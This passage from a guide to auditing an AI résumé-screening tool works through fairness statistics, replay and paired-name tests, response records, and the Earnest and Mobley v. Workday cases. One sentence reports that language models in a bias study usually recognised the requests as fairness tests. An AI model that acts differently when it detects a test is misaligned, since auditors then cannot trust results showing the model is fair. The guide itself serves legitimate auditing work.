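2. Calculate how much the gap between the groups would typically vary if both had that rate: √[0.178 × 0.822 × (1/500 + 1/400)] ≈ 0.0256, or about 2.6 percentage points.
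3. Divide the actual gap of 5 points by this figure. The result, known as *z*, is about 1.95.
4. Convert *z* into a *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction if the true rates are equal. Here *p* is about 0.051.

By convention, a *p*-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant, and April's result was slightly above that threshold. If the tool had advanced 59 women instead of 60, *p* would have been 0.04.

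A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error (its typical variation by chance) is:

√[(1 − 0.15)/60 + (1 − 0.20)/100] ≈ 0.149

The 95% interval runs from 0.75 × e^(−1.96 × 0.149) to 0.75 × e^(1.96 × 0.149), or from about 0.56 to 1.00. April's figures are therefore compatible both with equal treatment and with a tool that advances women at little more than half the rate for men.

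The officer would be wrong to write "no significant difference" and close the file. If version 2's true rates are 20% and 15%, this test will miss the difference in about half of all months.

May's counts are the same as April's, so over the two months the tool advanced 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 800 women. The ratio is still 0.75, but chance is now a poor explanation for the gap because *z* has risen to about 2.76 and *p* has fallen to about 0.006. The interval has narrowed to between 0.61 and 0.92.

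These figures still don't prove that the true ratio is below 0.8, because the interval extends to 0.92. At the same monthly counts, the employer would need 21 months of data before the whole interval fell below 0.8. If it waited that long to act, it would reject thousands more women. The plan should therefore apply the 0.8 limit to the observed ratio and treat a breach as a reason to investigate.

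Each month's record should combine the figure, its uncertainty and the consequence under the plan:

| Month | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| March, version 1 | Ratio 0.95 (95% interval 0.73 to 1.24). No alert. The data do not rule out a moderate difference in either direction. |
| April, version 2 | Ratio 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00), *p* = 0.051. Below 0.8, so an alert. One month's data do not rule out chance. |
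| May, version 2 | Ratio 0.75 for the month. For April and May together, 0.75 (0.61 to 0.92), *p* = 0.006. Alert continues. |

May's entry should also record whether the plan provided for combining months. If the officer combined them only because April's *p*-value was disappointing, 0.006 overstates the evidence.

### False alarms

The four-fifths rule produces many false alarms when numbers are small, and the guidelines allow an exception for such cases. Suppose an employer has 50 male and 50 female applicants a month, and its tool has a true selection rate of 20% for both. The women's rate will be less than four-fifths of the men's in about 28% of months, and the men's rate will be less than four-fifths of the women's just as often. One group or the other will therefore appear to suffer adverse impact in about 56% of months.

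When the true rates are equal, the chance that women's ratio falls below 0.8 drops to about 5% with 500 men and 400 women. It is about 9% with 300 in each group, the minimum in the example plan.

Frequent testing brings the problem back. If the true rates are equal and the employer runs twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is:

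1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

If an organization tests an unbiased system for bias against six groups every month, using a 5% significance level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year exceeds 97%. Staff who receive repeated false alarms may start to ignore them.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days in which nothing changed to measure how often software that detects changes in data raises false alarms. The population stability index, which lenders commonly use to compare new applicants with earlier ones, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, but on an average of 1.6 days when each had 200. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, raised almost no false alarms but also detected almost none of the changes that Singh introduced later. An employer choosing a detector should ask both how often it raises false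 alarms and how often it detects real changes.

Monthly measures of accuracy fluctuate too. Xu's mortgage study measured how well a model ranked borrowers by their likelihood of early repayment. Xu simulated this measure as if the link between scores and repayment had never changed. For a model retrained every year, the simulation reproduced 78% of the measure's month-to-month variance. Most of the movement on a dashboard that tracks such a measure may therefore not reflect a change in that link.

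### Corrections for multiple tests

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. For twelve tests and a total risk of 5%, a result is significant only if its *p*-value is below 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 0.004. The results for April alone and for April and May combined would not be significant, but the result for April to June would be, with a *p*-value of about 0.0007. The correction also makes real problems harder to find. In any single month, a test this strict would detect version 2's gap only about 18% of the time.

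The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and suits a quarterly review of many groups. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags, and works as follows:

1. Sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply each one's position in the list by 0.05 and divide by the number of tests.
3. Find the last *p*-value that is no larger than its limit, and flag it and everything before it.

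Suppose six groups have *p*-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.70. The first three limits are about 0.008, 0.017 and 0.025, so the procedure flags those three groups. Bonferroni would flag only the first.

These corrections work when the employer knows how many tests it will run. If it doesn't, it can set the permitted risk at 2.5% for the first test and halve it for each later one, which keeps the total below 5%. By the sixth test, however, a result must have a *p*-value below 0.0008 to count as significant.

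### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to tell a lasting change in a process from ordinary variation. One type, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, adds up small deviations that no single month would reveal. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026), which uses such charts to detect deterioration in language models, gives the formula:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

Here *z*ₜ is the month's standardised result, *S*ₜ is the running total and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, *h*.

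With the common settings *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, the example employer's total would stay at zero from January to March, when *z* is about 0.38. It would rise to 1.45 in April, 2.90 in May and 4.35 in June, when the chart would raise an alarm. If the tool's true rates were equal, the chart would raise a false alarm about once every 28 years on average.

That low rate applies to one chart with a well-chosen limit. In a simulation in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, the software tracked twelve indicators and set their limits from only two past series. Individual charts raised false alarms in 4% to 58% of new series, and at least one of the twelve did so in 98.5%. An employer with three months of history should therefore calculate its limits from the expected variation in its counts rather than setting them just above the highest value so far.

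### Tests that stay valid at every look

Ordinary *p*-values are valid only if the employer decides in advance when to test. If an employer checks every day and stops when the result becomes significant, the risk of a false alarm is much higher than 5%. A newer family of methods removes this restriction. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) applies one of them to fairness.

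Imagine a sceptic who believes that the tool favours men and bets on its decisions, starting with a wealth of 1. For the example employer, the test could work like this:

1. Pair each woman with a man in order of application. April has 400 pairs, with 100 men left over.
2. Before seeing each pair's results, choose a stake, λ. In this example it is always 0.2.
3. If only the man advances, multiply the wealth by 1.2. If only the woman advances, multiply it by 0.8. If both or neither advance, leave it unchanged.
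4. Raise an alert if the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted risk of a false alarm. For a 5% risk, the limit is 20.

As a formula, with *m*ₜ and *w*ₜ equal to 1 if the man or woman in pair *t* advances and 0 otherwise:

*K*ₜ = *K*ₜ₋₁ × [1 + λ(*m*ₜ − *w*ₜ)]

If men and women have the same true selection rate, the sceptic is as likely to win a bet as to lose it, so the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The employer can check the wealth after every pair without increasing that risk. Statisticians call the wealth an e-value, and *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that e-values from successive periods can be multiplied together to combine their evidence.

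At version 2's selection rates, only the man would typically advance in 68 of 400 pairs, and only the woman in 48. The wealth at the end of April would be 1.2⁶⁸ × 0.8⁴⁸, or about 5.4. It would pass 20 around 24 May and reach about 29 by the end of the month. The employer would have strong evidence a month earlier than with the CUSUM chart, although other settings for either method would change the dates.

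When the alert comes depends on when the test starts. If the sceptic had begun in January, the near-equal results under version 1 would have reduced the wealth to about 0.005 by the end of March, and the alert would not have come until late August. Chugg and colleagues limit such losses by adjusting the stake after each pair, using only earlier results. The employer can also restart the test with a wealth of 1 for each new version. Each restart adds a risk of a false alarm, so an employer that expects four versions a year could raise the limit from 20 to 80 to keep the total risk at 5%.

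Chugg and colleagues also allow a tolerance, so that the test ignores gaps too small to matter. The sceptic splits the money between two bets, one on each group, and the limit becomes 2/α, or 40. But the test takes much longer when the true gap is close to the tolerance. With a gap of 5 points and a tolerance of 4, it would need at least 25 times as many applicants as with no tolerance.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports a similar pattern for another sequential method, which can also stop early when a model appears to comply. The method was tested on models that predict income, with a tolerance of 5 points. When men's and women's selection rates differed by about 17 points, the audit stopped after roughly 200 decisions on average. When they differed by about 9 points, it took roughly 2,400. A conventional test used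 4,000 in every case. However, for the 9-point gaps the sequential audit reached the right answer in only 70% to 75% of runs, against 95% to 100% for the conventional test. Most of the other runs were inconclusive, and few gave a wrong answer. The method's stopping limits do not guarantee a particular error rate.

Confidence intervals have the same weakness as *p*-values if staff look at them repeatedly. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that take less than a millisecond to update an interval after each decision. The paper distinguishes intervals that are reliable at any one moment from wider intervals that are reliable at all moments together. April's interval of 0.56 to 1.00 is the narrower kind, which suits a scheduled monthly report, but a live dashboard needs the wider kind.

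The example employer could sensibly use the 0.8 limit for early warning and the betting test for stronger evidence. The 0.8 limit will cause a false alarm in some years, which is acceptable as long as an alert only requires somebody to look into the result.

### Replayed applications and paired résumés

Running old applications through a new version of the tool shows the effect of changing the tool, which monthly figures can't separate from a change in who applies. Before 1 April, the example employer could have run March's applications through version 2 and compared the results with version 1's.

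Suppose version 2 rejects 20 women whom version 1 advanced, and advances four whom version 1 rejected, while the number of men who advance stays at 100. The women's total falls from 76 to 60. McNemar's test uses only the people whose result changed. With *b* changes in one direction and *c* in the other, the test statistic is:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (|20 − 4| − 1)² ÷ 24 ≈ 9.4

This corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.002. Comparing March's women with April's, who are different people, gives a *p*-value of about 0.13 for the same fall from 76 to 60. The replay is more sensitive because each applicant serves as their own comparison. With the replay, the employer would also have learned of the fall before version 2 rejected anyone.

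A replay set becomes outdated as jobs and applicants change. When the employer replaces the set, it should run both the old and new sets on the same version of the AI system, so that an auditor can compare results from before and after the replacement.

Paired tests apply the same idea to one applicant with two identities, as in the first-name example earlier. They suit language models, which may react to details that nobody programmed them to use. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Every model released from 2024 on showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in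 favour of Black names. An employer that switches models therefore can't rely on its old test results, and may find that the new model favours a different group.

The prompt can also affect the result. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reviews earlier studies with conflicting findings, including one in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 prompt templates. The record of a paired test should therefore include the exact prompt.

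In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) examined how much a test's design affects its result. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, and chose their main test before collecting any data. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. To check that their method could detect bias, they added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. The method measured an added difference of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably detect differences of 0.05 or 0.10. Such a check makes a null result much more convincing, because without it the test may have been too weak to find a bias.

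In the same study, being listed first raised candidates by 0.11 positions on average, at least as much as the largest measured effect of race. The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in the name or only in a hobby, and they usually identified these requests as fairness tests. An employer whose tool ranks several candidates together should therefore vary their order, include candidates of different quality, and test the tool in the format that recruiters use.

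Bias can also promote unqualified people, so *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) includes unqualified candidates. The design gives each of 100 base candidates a neutral version and nine versions with different signals of sex, age, residence, language or disability. It calculates nine measures and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In the demonstration, changes in scores and shortlists stayed within tolerance, but two measures of ranking gave borderline results, one of them for the neutral version. Six of the seven authors work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, and language models wrote the résumés, so the demonstration is better evidence that the design is practical than that any particular product is fair.

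### The test record

The record of a test has to let somebody else repeat it. For April, the example employer's record might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan | Monitoring plan approved in December, with its hash |
| Run and sign-off | Analyst ran the test on 4 May; compliance officer signed on 5 May |
| System and stage | Screening tool, version 2, first screening |
| Period | 1 to 30 April |
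| Data extract | Location, hash and time of extraction; 1,000 applications, which matches the careers website |
| Excluded cases | 100 applicants of unstated sex, of whom 18 advanced |
| Code | Version of the calculation script and of each software library |
| Counts | 100 of 500 men and 60 of 400 women advanced |
| Result | Ratio 0.75; 95% interval 0.56 to 1.00; *p* = 0.051; bounds for unstated sex 0.55 to 1.09 |
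| Running test | Started at 1 on 1 April; stake 0.2; wealth 5.4 on 30 April |
| Outcome under the plan | Ratio below 0.8; alert raised |
| Departures from the plan | None |

The code version matters because small programming choices can change a result. For example, one script may count a withdrawn application as a rejection while another leaves it out. Excluded cases need their own counts because leaving them out can also change the result.

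For a replay or a paired test, the employer should also record the test set and its hash, the prompt and model settings, the order in which candidates appeared, and the result of any planted difference. Developers can store some of this in tools they already have. Foalem and colleagues give the example of Weights & Biases, which developers use to log a model's prediction errors during training and validation.

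Tests that find no disparity need the same fields in the record as tests that do, because they are the employer's evidence of monitoring in the months when no problem appeared. Leaving them out also distorts the statistics. If an analyst tries 20 ways of defining an applicant and saves only the one with the most favorable ratio, the confidence interval around that ratio means very little. Software can discourage this by creating a numbered record when a test starts and adding the result when it ends, so that abandoned runs are recorded too.

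If the employer finds in August that the script has miscounted withdrawn applications since January, it should run the corrected script on each month's saved extract and add the results as new records, with the reason for the change.

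## Recording what was done about a warning

On 4 May, the example employer's analyst finds that in April, version 2 advanced women at three-quarters the rate of men. This counts as an alert under the monitoring plan, so the employer now has a dated record that it knew of a possible problem. If the file contains nothing after that date, a plaintiff can use the monitoring to argue that the employer knew and did nothing.

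### From the alert to the remedy

The employer should open a response record on the day of the alert and add to it until the case is closed. For April's alert, the finished record might contain:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | April ratio 0.75, below the limit of 0.8; link to the test record |
| Person responsible | Compliance officer |
| Deadlines | First decision by 6 May; findings by 4 June |
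| Immediate measure | From 7 May, a recruiter rereads every application scoring 60 to 64, whatever the applicant's sex |
| Investigation | Check of the counts; replay of March's applications through version 2; questions to the provider |
| Causes considered | Chance, faulty data, different applicants, the new scoring model |
| Alternatives tested | Version 1; version 2 with a lower threshold for everyone |
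| Decision and reason | Withdraw version 2 on 1 July, because the replay traced the fall to the new model |
| Approval | Finance director, 4 June |
| Check after the fix | Ratios for July, August and September, separately and combined |
| People affected and remedy | 1,020 women rejected from April to June; version 1 rescreens everyone rejected in those months |

The immediate measure protects some applicants before anyone knows the cause. The woman version 2 rejected on 10 June scored 61, so recruiter R7 read her application that afternoon. Recruiters' reversals go into separate entries, so the tool's own selection rates for May and June remain comparable with April's.

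The employer needs to record the evidence for and against each cause it considers. A log that matches the careers website's 1,000 applications makes missing records an unlikely explanation. In the replay, version 2 dropped 20 of the women who were successful in March and added only four others, which is evidence against both chance and a change in who applied.

The employer should also check how recruiters used the tool. For a hospital scenario, Ojewale and colleagues propose that investigators check how often doctors accepted AI-drafted notes with few edits.

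The employer should also record the alternatives it rejected. Under Title VII, a plaintiff can win even if the procedure is job-related by showing that the employer refused an effective alternative with less adverse impact. Suppose a lower threshold would have let version 2 advance 120 men and 78 women in March. The ratio would have been 0.81, just above the limit, but the employer would have had to interview 38 more people than at the usual threshold. Version 1 comes closer to equal rates with fewer extra interviews. The provider had promised that version 2 would better predict who passes interviews, so the employer should also record what it expects to lose by withdrawing version 2.

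The head of recruitment approved version 2's release, and the head of compliance waived its bias test. Either of them would be judging their own earlier decision, so the finance director approves this one.

The check after the fix has to last three months, because one month of data under version 1 is not enough to rule out a true ratio below 0.8.

To work out who was affected, the employer can start from version 1's selection rate. At 19%, 228 women would have advanced from April to June, 48 more than the 180 who did. If March's pattern holds, rescreening would find about 60 rejected women whom version 1 would have advanced. This is more than 48 because version 2 also advanced about 12 women whom version 1 would have rejected. The employer also rescreens men so that the remedy does not treat applicants differently by sex. It can then invite the people it finds to interview for jobs still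 open or for the next suitable vacancy, and record their replies.

### Explaining the eight weeks

Version 2 kept screening applicants for just over eight weeks after the first alert. The employer will have to justify that delay, and its case depends on what it wrote down at the time:

| Date | Defensible file | Empty file |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May | April's result and alert; compliance officer takes charge | April's result and alert |
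| 6 May | Permission to keep using version 2 until 4 June, with reasons and the rereading of near misses | Nothing |
| 24 May | Running test reaches 20; officer orders the replay | Automatic alert that nobody opened |
| 3 June | Combined result for April and May, with the replay's findings | Combined result |
| 4 June | Decision to withdraw version 2; reasons why this must wait until 1 July | Nothing |
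| 1 July | Version 1 restored; check and rescreening scheduled | Change record: "back to version 1" |

The file contains three warnings but no record of what was done about them, and a plaintiff could present the withdrawal that followed as an admission that the employer knew version 2 was at fault.

The employer's response in May is fairly easy to defend, because one month's figures did not rule out chance and it protected applicants near the threshold while it investigated. Its response in June is harder to defend, because by 3 June chance was a poor explanation and the replay pointed to the new model. "We were still testing alternatives" would be a weak reason for keeping the new model, since the employer could have gone back to version 1 and continued testing.

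Suppose instead that the provider had shut down version 1 and needed until the end of June to restore it. The file should then contain the provider's message and the date of the employer's request. A plaintiff could still ask why recruiters did not screen June's applications by hand, which would have taken 250 hours. The employer might have good reasons, but they will be more convincing if it wrote them down on 4 June than if its lawyers supply them in November. An employer covered by the AI Act's duties would also need to record why it did not suspend the tool and when it informed the provider.

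### Changing nothing, and temporary waivers

Some alerts are false alarms, and an employer that changes its tool after every alert may make the tool worse. A decision to change nothing is defensible if the record includes the evidence, the reason, the name of the person who decided and a result that would reopen the case. On 6 May, the finance director could reasonably write: "April's gap may be due to chance. We will keep version 2 until we have May's figures and withdraw it if the combined data show a gap in the same direction." An entry that read only "Not significant, closed" would omit the risk that the gap was real.

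An employer might also keep a tool because it believes the job justifies the difference. It then needs evidence that the score predicts performance in that job, and a record of the less harmful options it tried. The employer is making a stronger claim than "we need more data", and a provider's general accuracy report is unlikely to support it.

The permission of 6 May is a temporary waiver, because it lets the employer keep using a version that has crossed a limit. It should name the rule it departs from, the jobs it covers, the interim protections and the expiry date. The employer must decide in advance what happens if nobody acts by that date. In the example, recruiters would take over the screening on 5 June unless the finance director signed an extension.

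Extending a waiver requires new facts. The new facts on 4 June were the replay's findings and the provider's timetable for restoring version 1. If someone renews a waiver every month with the same sentence, an auditor may reasonably conclude that the employer has abandoned the limit.

### The Earnest settlement

In 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million and to change how it tests and documents its lending models. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement filed in court in place of a lawsuit, sets out the terms. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

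Several of the allegations concern missing records. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any departure from a model's recommendation. In practice, the attorney general alleged, underwriters could override the models until 2018, and Earnest had no practice for recording those decisions. Another policy required the compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion complied with the company's fair lending policy, but the officer never received any. The policy became evidence against Earnest, which had identified a safeguard and not carried it out.

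The attorney general also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Until September 2017, its refinancing model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college or university, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. When staff rejected an applicant for a reason missing from a drop-down menu, they picked another reason, so some rejection notices were inaccurate.

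The settlement sets out in unusual detail what Earnest must now do:

- test its underwriting models every year, and again after trigger events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee
- keep an inventory of models with their training data, settings, dates of use and test results
- document every underwriting decision, whether by a model or a person, and keep the record for four years
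- set up an oversight team, and a process for responding when staff raise concerns about bias
- review its compliance within 180 days, correct any failings within another 90, and report to the attorney general within 60 days after that

Annual reports follow for three years, and the attorney general can request the raw data on Massachusetts consumers. If the example employer had agreed to similar terms, the release of version 2 would have been a trigger event requiring a test.

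The settlement binds only Earnest. Part of its legal basis has weakened because federal credit rules no longer recognise disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But the attorney general also relied on the state's consumer protection law, which the federal change did not repeal.

### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a provider of hiring software, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer turned him down. In May 2025, the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, because Mobley had substantially alleged a unified policy of using Workday's AI to score and sort applicants.

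More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit over Workday's AI hiring tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse the wider class action the plaintiffs want. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

Much of Workday's argument concerns gaps in the evidence. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the case, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. It also says that applicants report being rejected or hearing nothing in the same way from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. A decision record with the version and score would show whether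 the tool had scored each applicant.

The two sides have also fought over Workday's bias tests. The plaintiffs first asked for the group membership data that Workday had used to evaluate its models for bias. In a discovery order of 19 May in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the Northern District of California accepted Workday's statement that "no such data exists". She asked for further arguments about Workday's audit documents, but the plaintiffs did not submit any, according to a later order.

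The plaintiffs tried again to obtain the bias tests in April 2026 and lost. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Beeler ruled the tests were protected by attorney-client privilege. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice and the company had not given the data to a regulator. Favro adds in *AI Governance* that Beeler considered the tests relevant, so privilege was the only reason the plaintiffs could not have them. The district judge, Rita Lin, upheld the ruling on 24 June.

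The plaintiffs had argued that privilege covers what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts. Beeler accepted the principle but distinguished raw data from a lawyer's choice of what to analyse, which can reveal legal thinking. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, cautions that the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

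In the same order, Beeler refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday's contracts gave it no right to obtain the data on demand. Some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. She did order Workday to give the plaintiffs the reports on its own workforce that it had submitted to federal agencies. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so the reports were relevant to what it knew about possible disparities. Although the tests were shielded, the plaintiffs could still look elsewhere for evidence of what Workday knew.

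More cases are under way, including two listed in SGR's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*. *Harper v. Sirius XM* involves a claim that an AI-powered applicant tracking system perpetuated racial bias. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, the plaintiffs allege that the company compiled hidden "dossiers" on applicants.

### Does testing create liability?

Some employers avoid bias tests because they fear the results. An employer that has never compared outcomes for men and women has no damaging report for a plaintiff to demand, so the plaintiff must gather the data and pay for an expert. Once the employer has measured a ratio of 0.75, it can no longer say it was unaware of a gap, and each further month of using the tool looks more deliberate. The fear has some basis, since Beeler considered Workday's tests relevant.

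But ignorance is a weak defence, because disparate-impact claims do not require the plaintiff to prove that the employer knew of the disparity. Claims of intentional discrimination require more than knowledge of unequal effects, under a rule from the Supreme Court's *Hazen Paper* decision, which the Northern District of California cited in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). A test result alone therefore does not prove intent, though a long failure to act on the result may help a plaintiff argue intent. In the Earnest case, the attorney general repeatedly alleged that the lender "knew or should have known" that its practices were unlawful, and listed the lack of testing as a separate failure.

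Testing can also help an employer's defence, though it is riskiest for an employer that ignores the results. Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that California's rules make testing relevant evidence, and that Connecticut's new law lets courts and the state's human rights commission consider it. They advise employers to test for disparate impact even where no law requires an audit, and to document what they do about the results.

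Privilege limits what an employer can prove with its bias tests, though it seems to let the employer test without creating evidence for the other side. Beeler held that Workday had not given up privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet, because it had not used the results in court to argue that its tools were unbiased. Houston Harbaugh warns that a company that makes this argument in court puts the privilege over the underlying data at risk. An employer that wants to use its tests as proof of diligence should therefore expect to disclose them, including those from months with unfavorable results.

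The example employer also cannot easily claim privilege over routine monitoring. Compliance staff run its monthly comparison on a business schedule, whether or not a lawyer needs it to give advice. Copying a lawyer into the emails in June would not turn April's result into legal advice.

### Dual-track reviews

Employers usually compromise by running two separate reviews. Compliance staff carry out the scheduled monitoring and keep results and responses that the employer is prepared to show an auditor. Lawyers commission their own analyses to advise on legal risk. They choose the data and restrict access to the people who need it for that advice.

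Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* is an example of an open review. It summarises an outside firm's analysis of a tool that grades candidates from A to D. The analysis, completed in March 2026, found no evidence of disparate impact, but it covered only Workday's own applicants in the New York area over six months, for the five job profiles with the most applications. It also excluded people who had not stated their gender or race. The analysis offers little evidence about the thousands of other organisations that use Workday's software, and readers cannot compare it with the privileged tests.

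For April's alert, the example employer's compliance officer would keep an open file containing the ratio, the replay and the reasons for withdrawing version 2. A lawyer might separately estimate how many rejected women could sue and what a settlement would cost. The open file would record when the employer sought legal advice, but not the advice itself.

The arrangement fails if the employer moves an investigation to the lawyers whenever a result looks bad. An auditor would then find full records for January to March and almost nothing after 4 May. It also fails if the reason for a decision is recorded only in a privileged memo, because the employer would have to disclose the memo or leave the decision unexplained. The finance director should therefore base the withdrawal on the replay, which the employer can disclose, even if a lawyer has also recommended withdrawal.

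## Assembling an account that an auditor can follow

By the middle of July, the example employer has 6,000 decision records, six monthly results and a file on the withdrawal of version 2. An auditor given only these files would have to work out the order of events and might overlook an alert. The employer therefore needs an evidence package, which combines a short written account with the records behind it, arranged so that a reader can check each statement.

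### Records that don't depend on memory

The employer can write this account from its records only if each record has enough context for someone to describe what happened without relying on memory. That context is usually who acted, when, why and on which version of the tool. An entry that reads "0.75, alert" may be accurate, but a new compliance officer couldn't tell which month or version it refers to.

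In Ojewale and colleagues' example of the bank's chatbot, a complete trail would mean that investigators did not have to reconstruct versions, settings and approvals from memory, though they would still have to interview staff to find out why the customer received bad advice. Staff leave, so the employer should record its reasons when it makes a decision. If the head of compliance resigns in August, an auditor can still find out from the change record why the bias test for version 2 was skipped.

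The writer also has to know what each record can establish. According to *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026), a recorded approval establishes that someone made a particular decision, but not that the decision was wise or that the approver understood all its consequences. The employer can therefore write that the head of compliance waived the test, but not that they "carefully considered" the risk.

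### Contents of the package

| Part | What the example employer includes |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope and system description | First screening from January to June; both versions and their dates; what the tool decides and what recruiters decide |
| 2. Monitoring plan | The text approved in December, and any later versions |
| 3. Timeline | One page of dated events, up to the return of version 1 on 1 July |
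| 4. Results by version | Counts, selection rates, ratios and intervals for each month |
| 5. Alerts and responses | Every alert, with its outcome or the date of the next step |
| 6. Known gaps | 600 applicants of unstated sex; no bias test before version 2's release; no tests by age or disability; checks on the restored version 1 still to come |
| 7. Index of records | Number, date, contents, owner and location of every record |
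| 8. Integrity check | Latest hashes, who holds the outside copies, and how to repeat the check |

The plan comes before the results so that readers know the limit before they see whether the tool crossed it. The known gaps have their own part because an auditor will probably find them anyway, and will trust the rest of the account more if the employer has already listed them.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest that software export the selected events with their hashes and signatures. The employer should also keep a copy of every package it sends, so that if it later corrects a figure, an auditor can compare the original and corrected packages.

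This extract from the index gives the record numbers used below:

| Record | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| M-1 | December | Monitoring plan |
| C-1 and C-2 | 30 March | Approval of version 2; waiver of its bias test |
| C-3 | 1 April | Release of version 2 |
| T-1 to T-6 | February to July | Monthly results for January to June |
| A-1 | 4 May | Alert about April's result |
| A-2 | 6 May | Permission to keep using version 2 |
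| A-3 | 24 May | Second alert; order to replay March's applications |
| A-4 | 3 June | Findings of the replay |
| A-5 | 4 June | Decision to withdraw version 2 |
| C-4 | 1 July | Return to version 1 |
| D-1 to D-6000 | January to June | Decisions on applicants |

### A specimen paragraph

The account of version 2 could begin like this:

> Version 2 of the screening tool went live on 1 April (C-3). The head of compliance had waived the bias test before release because the model arrived late (C-2). In April, version 2 advanced 100 of 500 men and 60 of 400 women, so the women's rate was 0.75 of the men's (T-4). This was below the limit of 0.8 (M-1), so the analyst raised an alert on 4 May (A-1). On 6 May, the finance director allowed the employer to keep using version 2 until 4 June, with recruiters rereading near misses (A-2). In a replay of March's applications, version 2 advanced 60 women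 and version 1 advanced 76 (A-4). On 4 June, the finance director decided to withdraw version 2, citing the replay (A-5). The employer restored version 1 on 1 July (C-4).

The paragraph includes the finance director's reason for the withdrawal, which is recorded in A-5, but no claim that the new model caused the fall. It avoids words such as "promptly", which no record could support. A reader will notice that the employer took almost four weeks to carry out the decision of 4 June, so the next sentence should explain the delay and cite a record. If the employer has no such record, it should list the delay among the known gaps.

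### Claims, arguments and evidence

A timeline gives the order of events, but an auditor also wants to know what the employer thinks those events prove. Engineers of safety-critical systems set this out in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system or process has a particular property. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes how to use assurance cases for AI in its *Annexe 5* guidance, which is under review after a change in the law.

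The main elements of an assurance case are a claim, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement that someone could dispute, such as "the employer tested the tool every month". The evidence here is the six monthly results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this case, the plan required one result a month, the file contains six, and the total in each matches the number of applications received. Many cases also list assumptions, which are accepted without full proof. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which applies the method to a computer model of UK airspace, treats assumptions as a separate element.

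The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* includes a template for fairness claims about digital mental health services. The template divides fairness into bias mitigation, non-exclusion, non-discrimination and equitable impact. The institute warns against using its templates as checklists. The example employer makes a much narrower claim, that it monitored the tool from January to June.

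Even that claim is too vague to check. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that four things must be settled before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. Zhao's invented example is a firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The firm's policy requires an approval on a separate authorisation server before the agent sends any attachment outside the firm. For one email, the agent's own log contains a user's confirmation, but the server's complete log has no approval, so that email alone contradicts the firm's claim. For another, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour, so the auditor can't decide whether anyone approved the email and should name the missing record.

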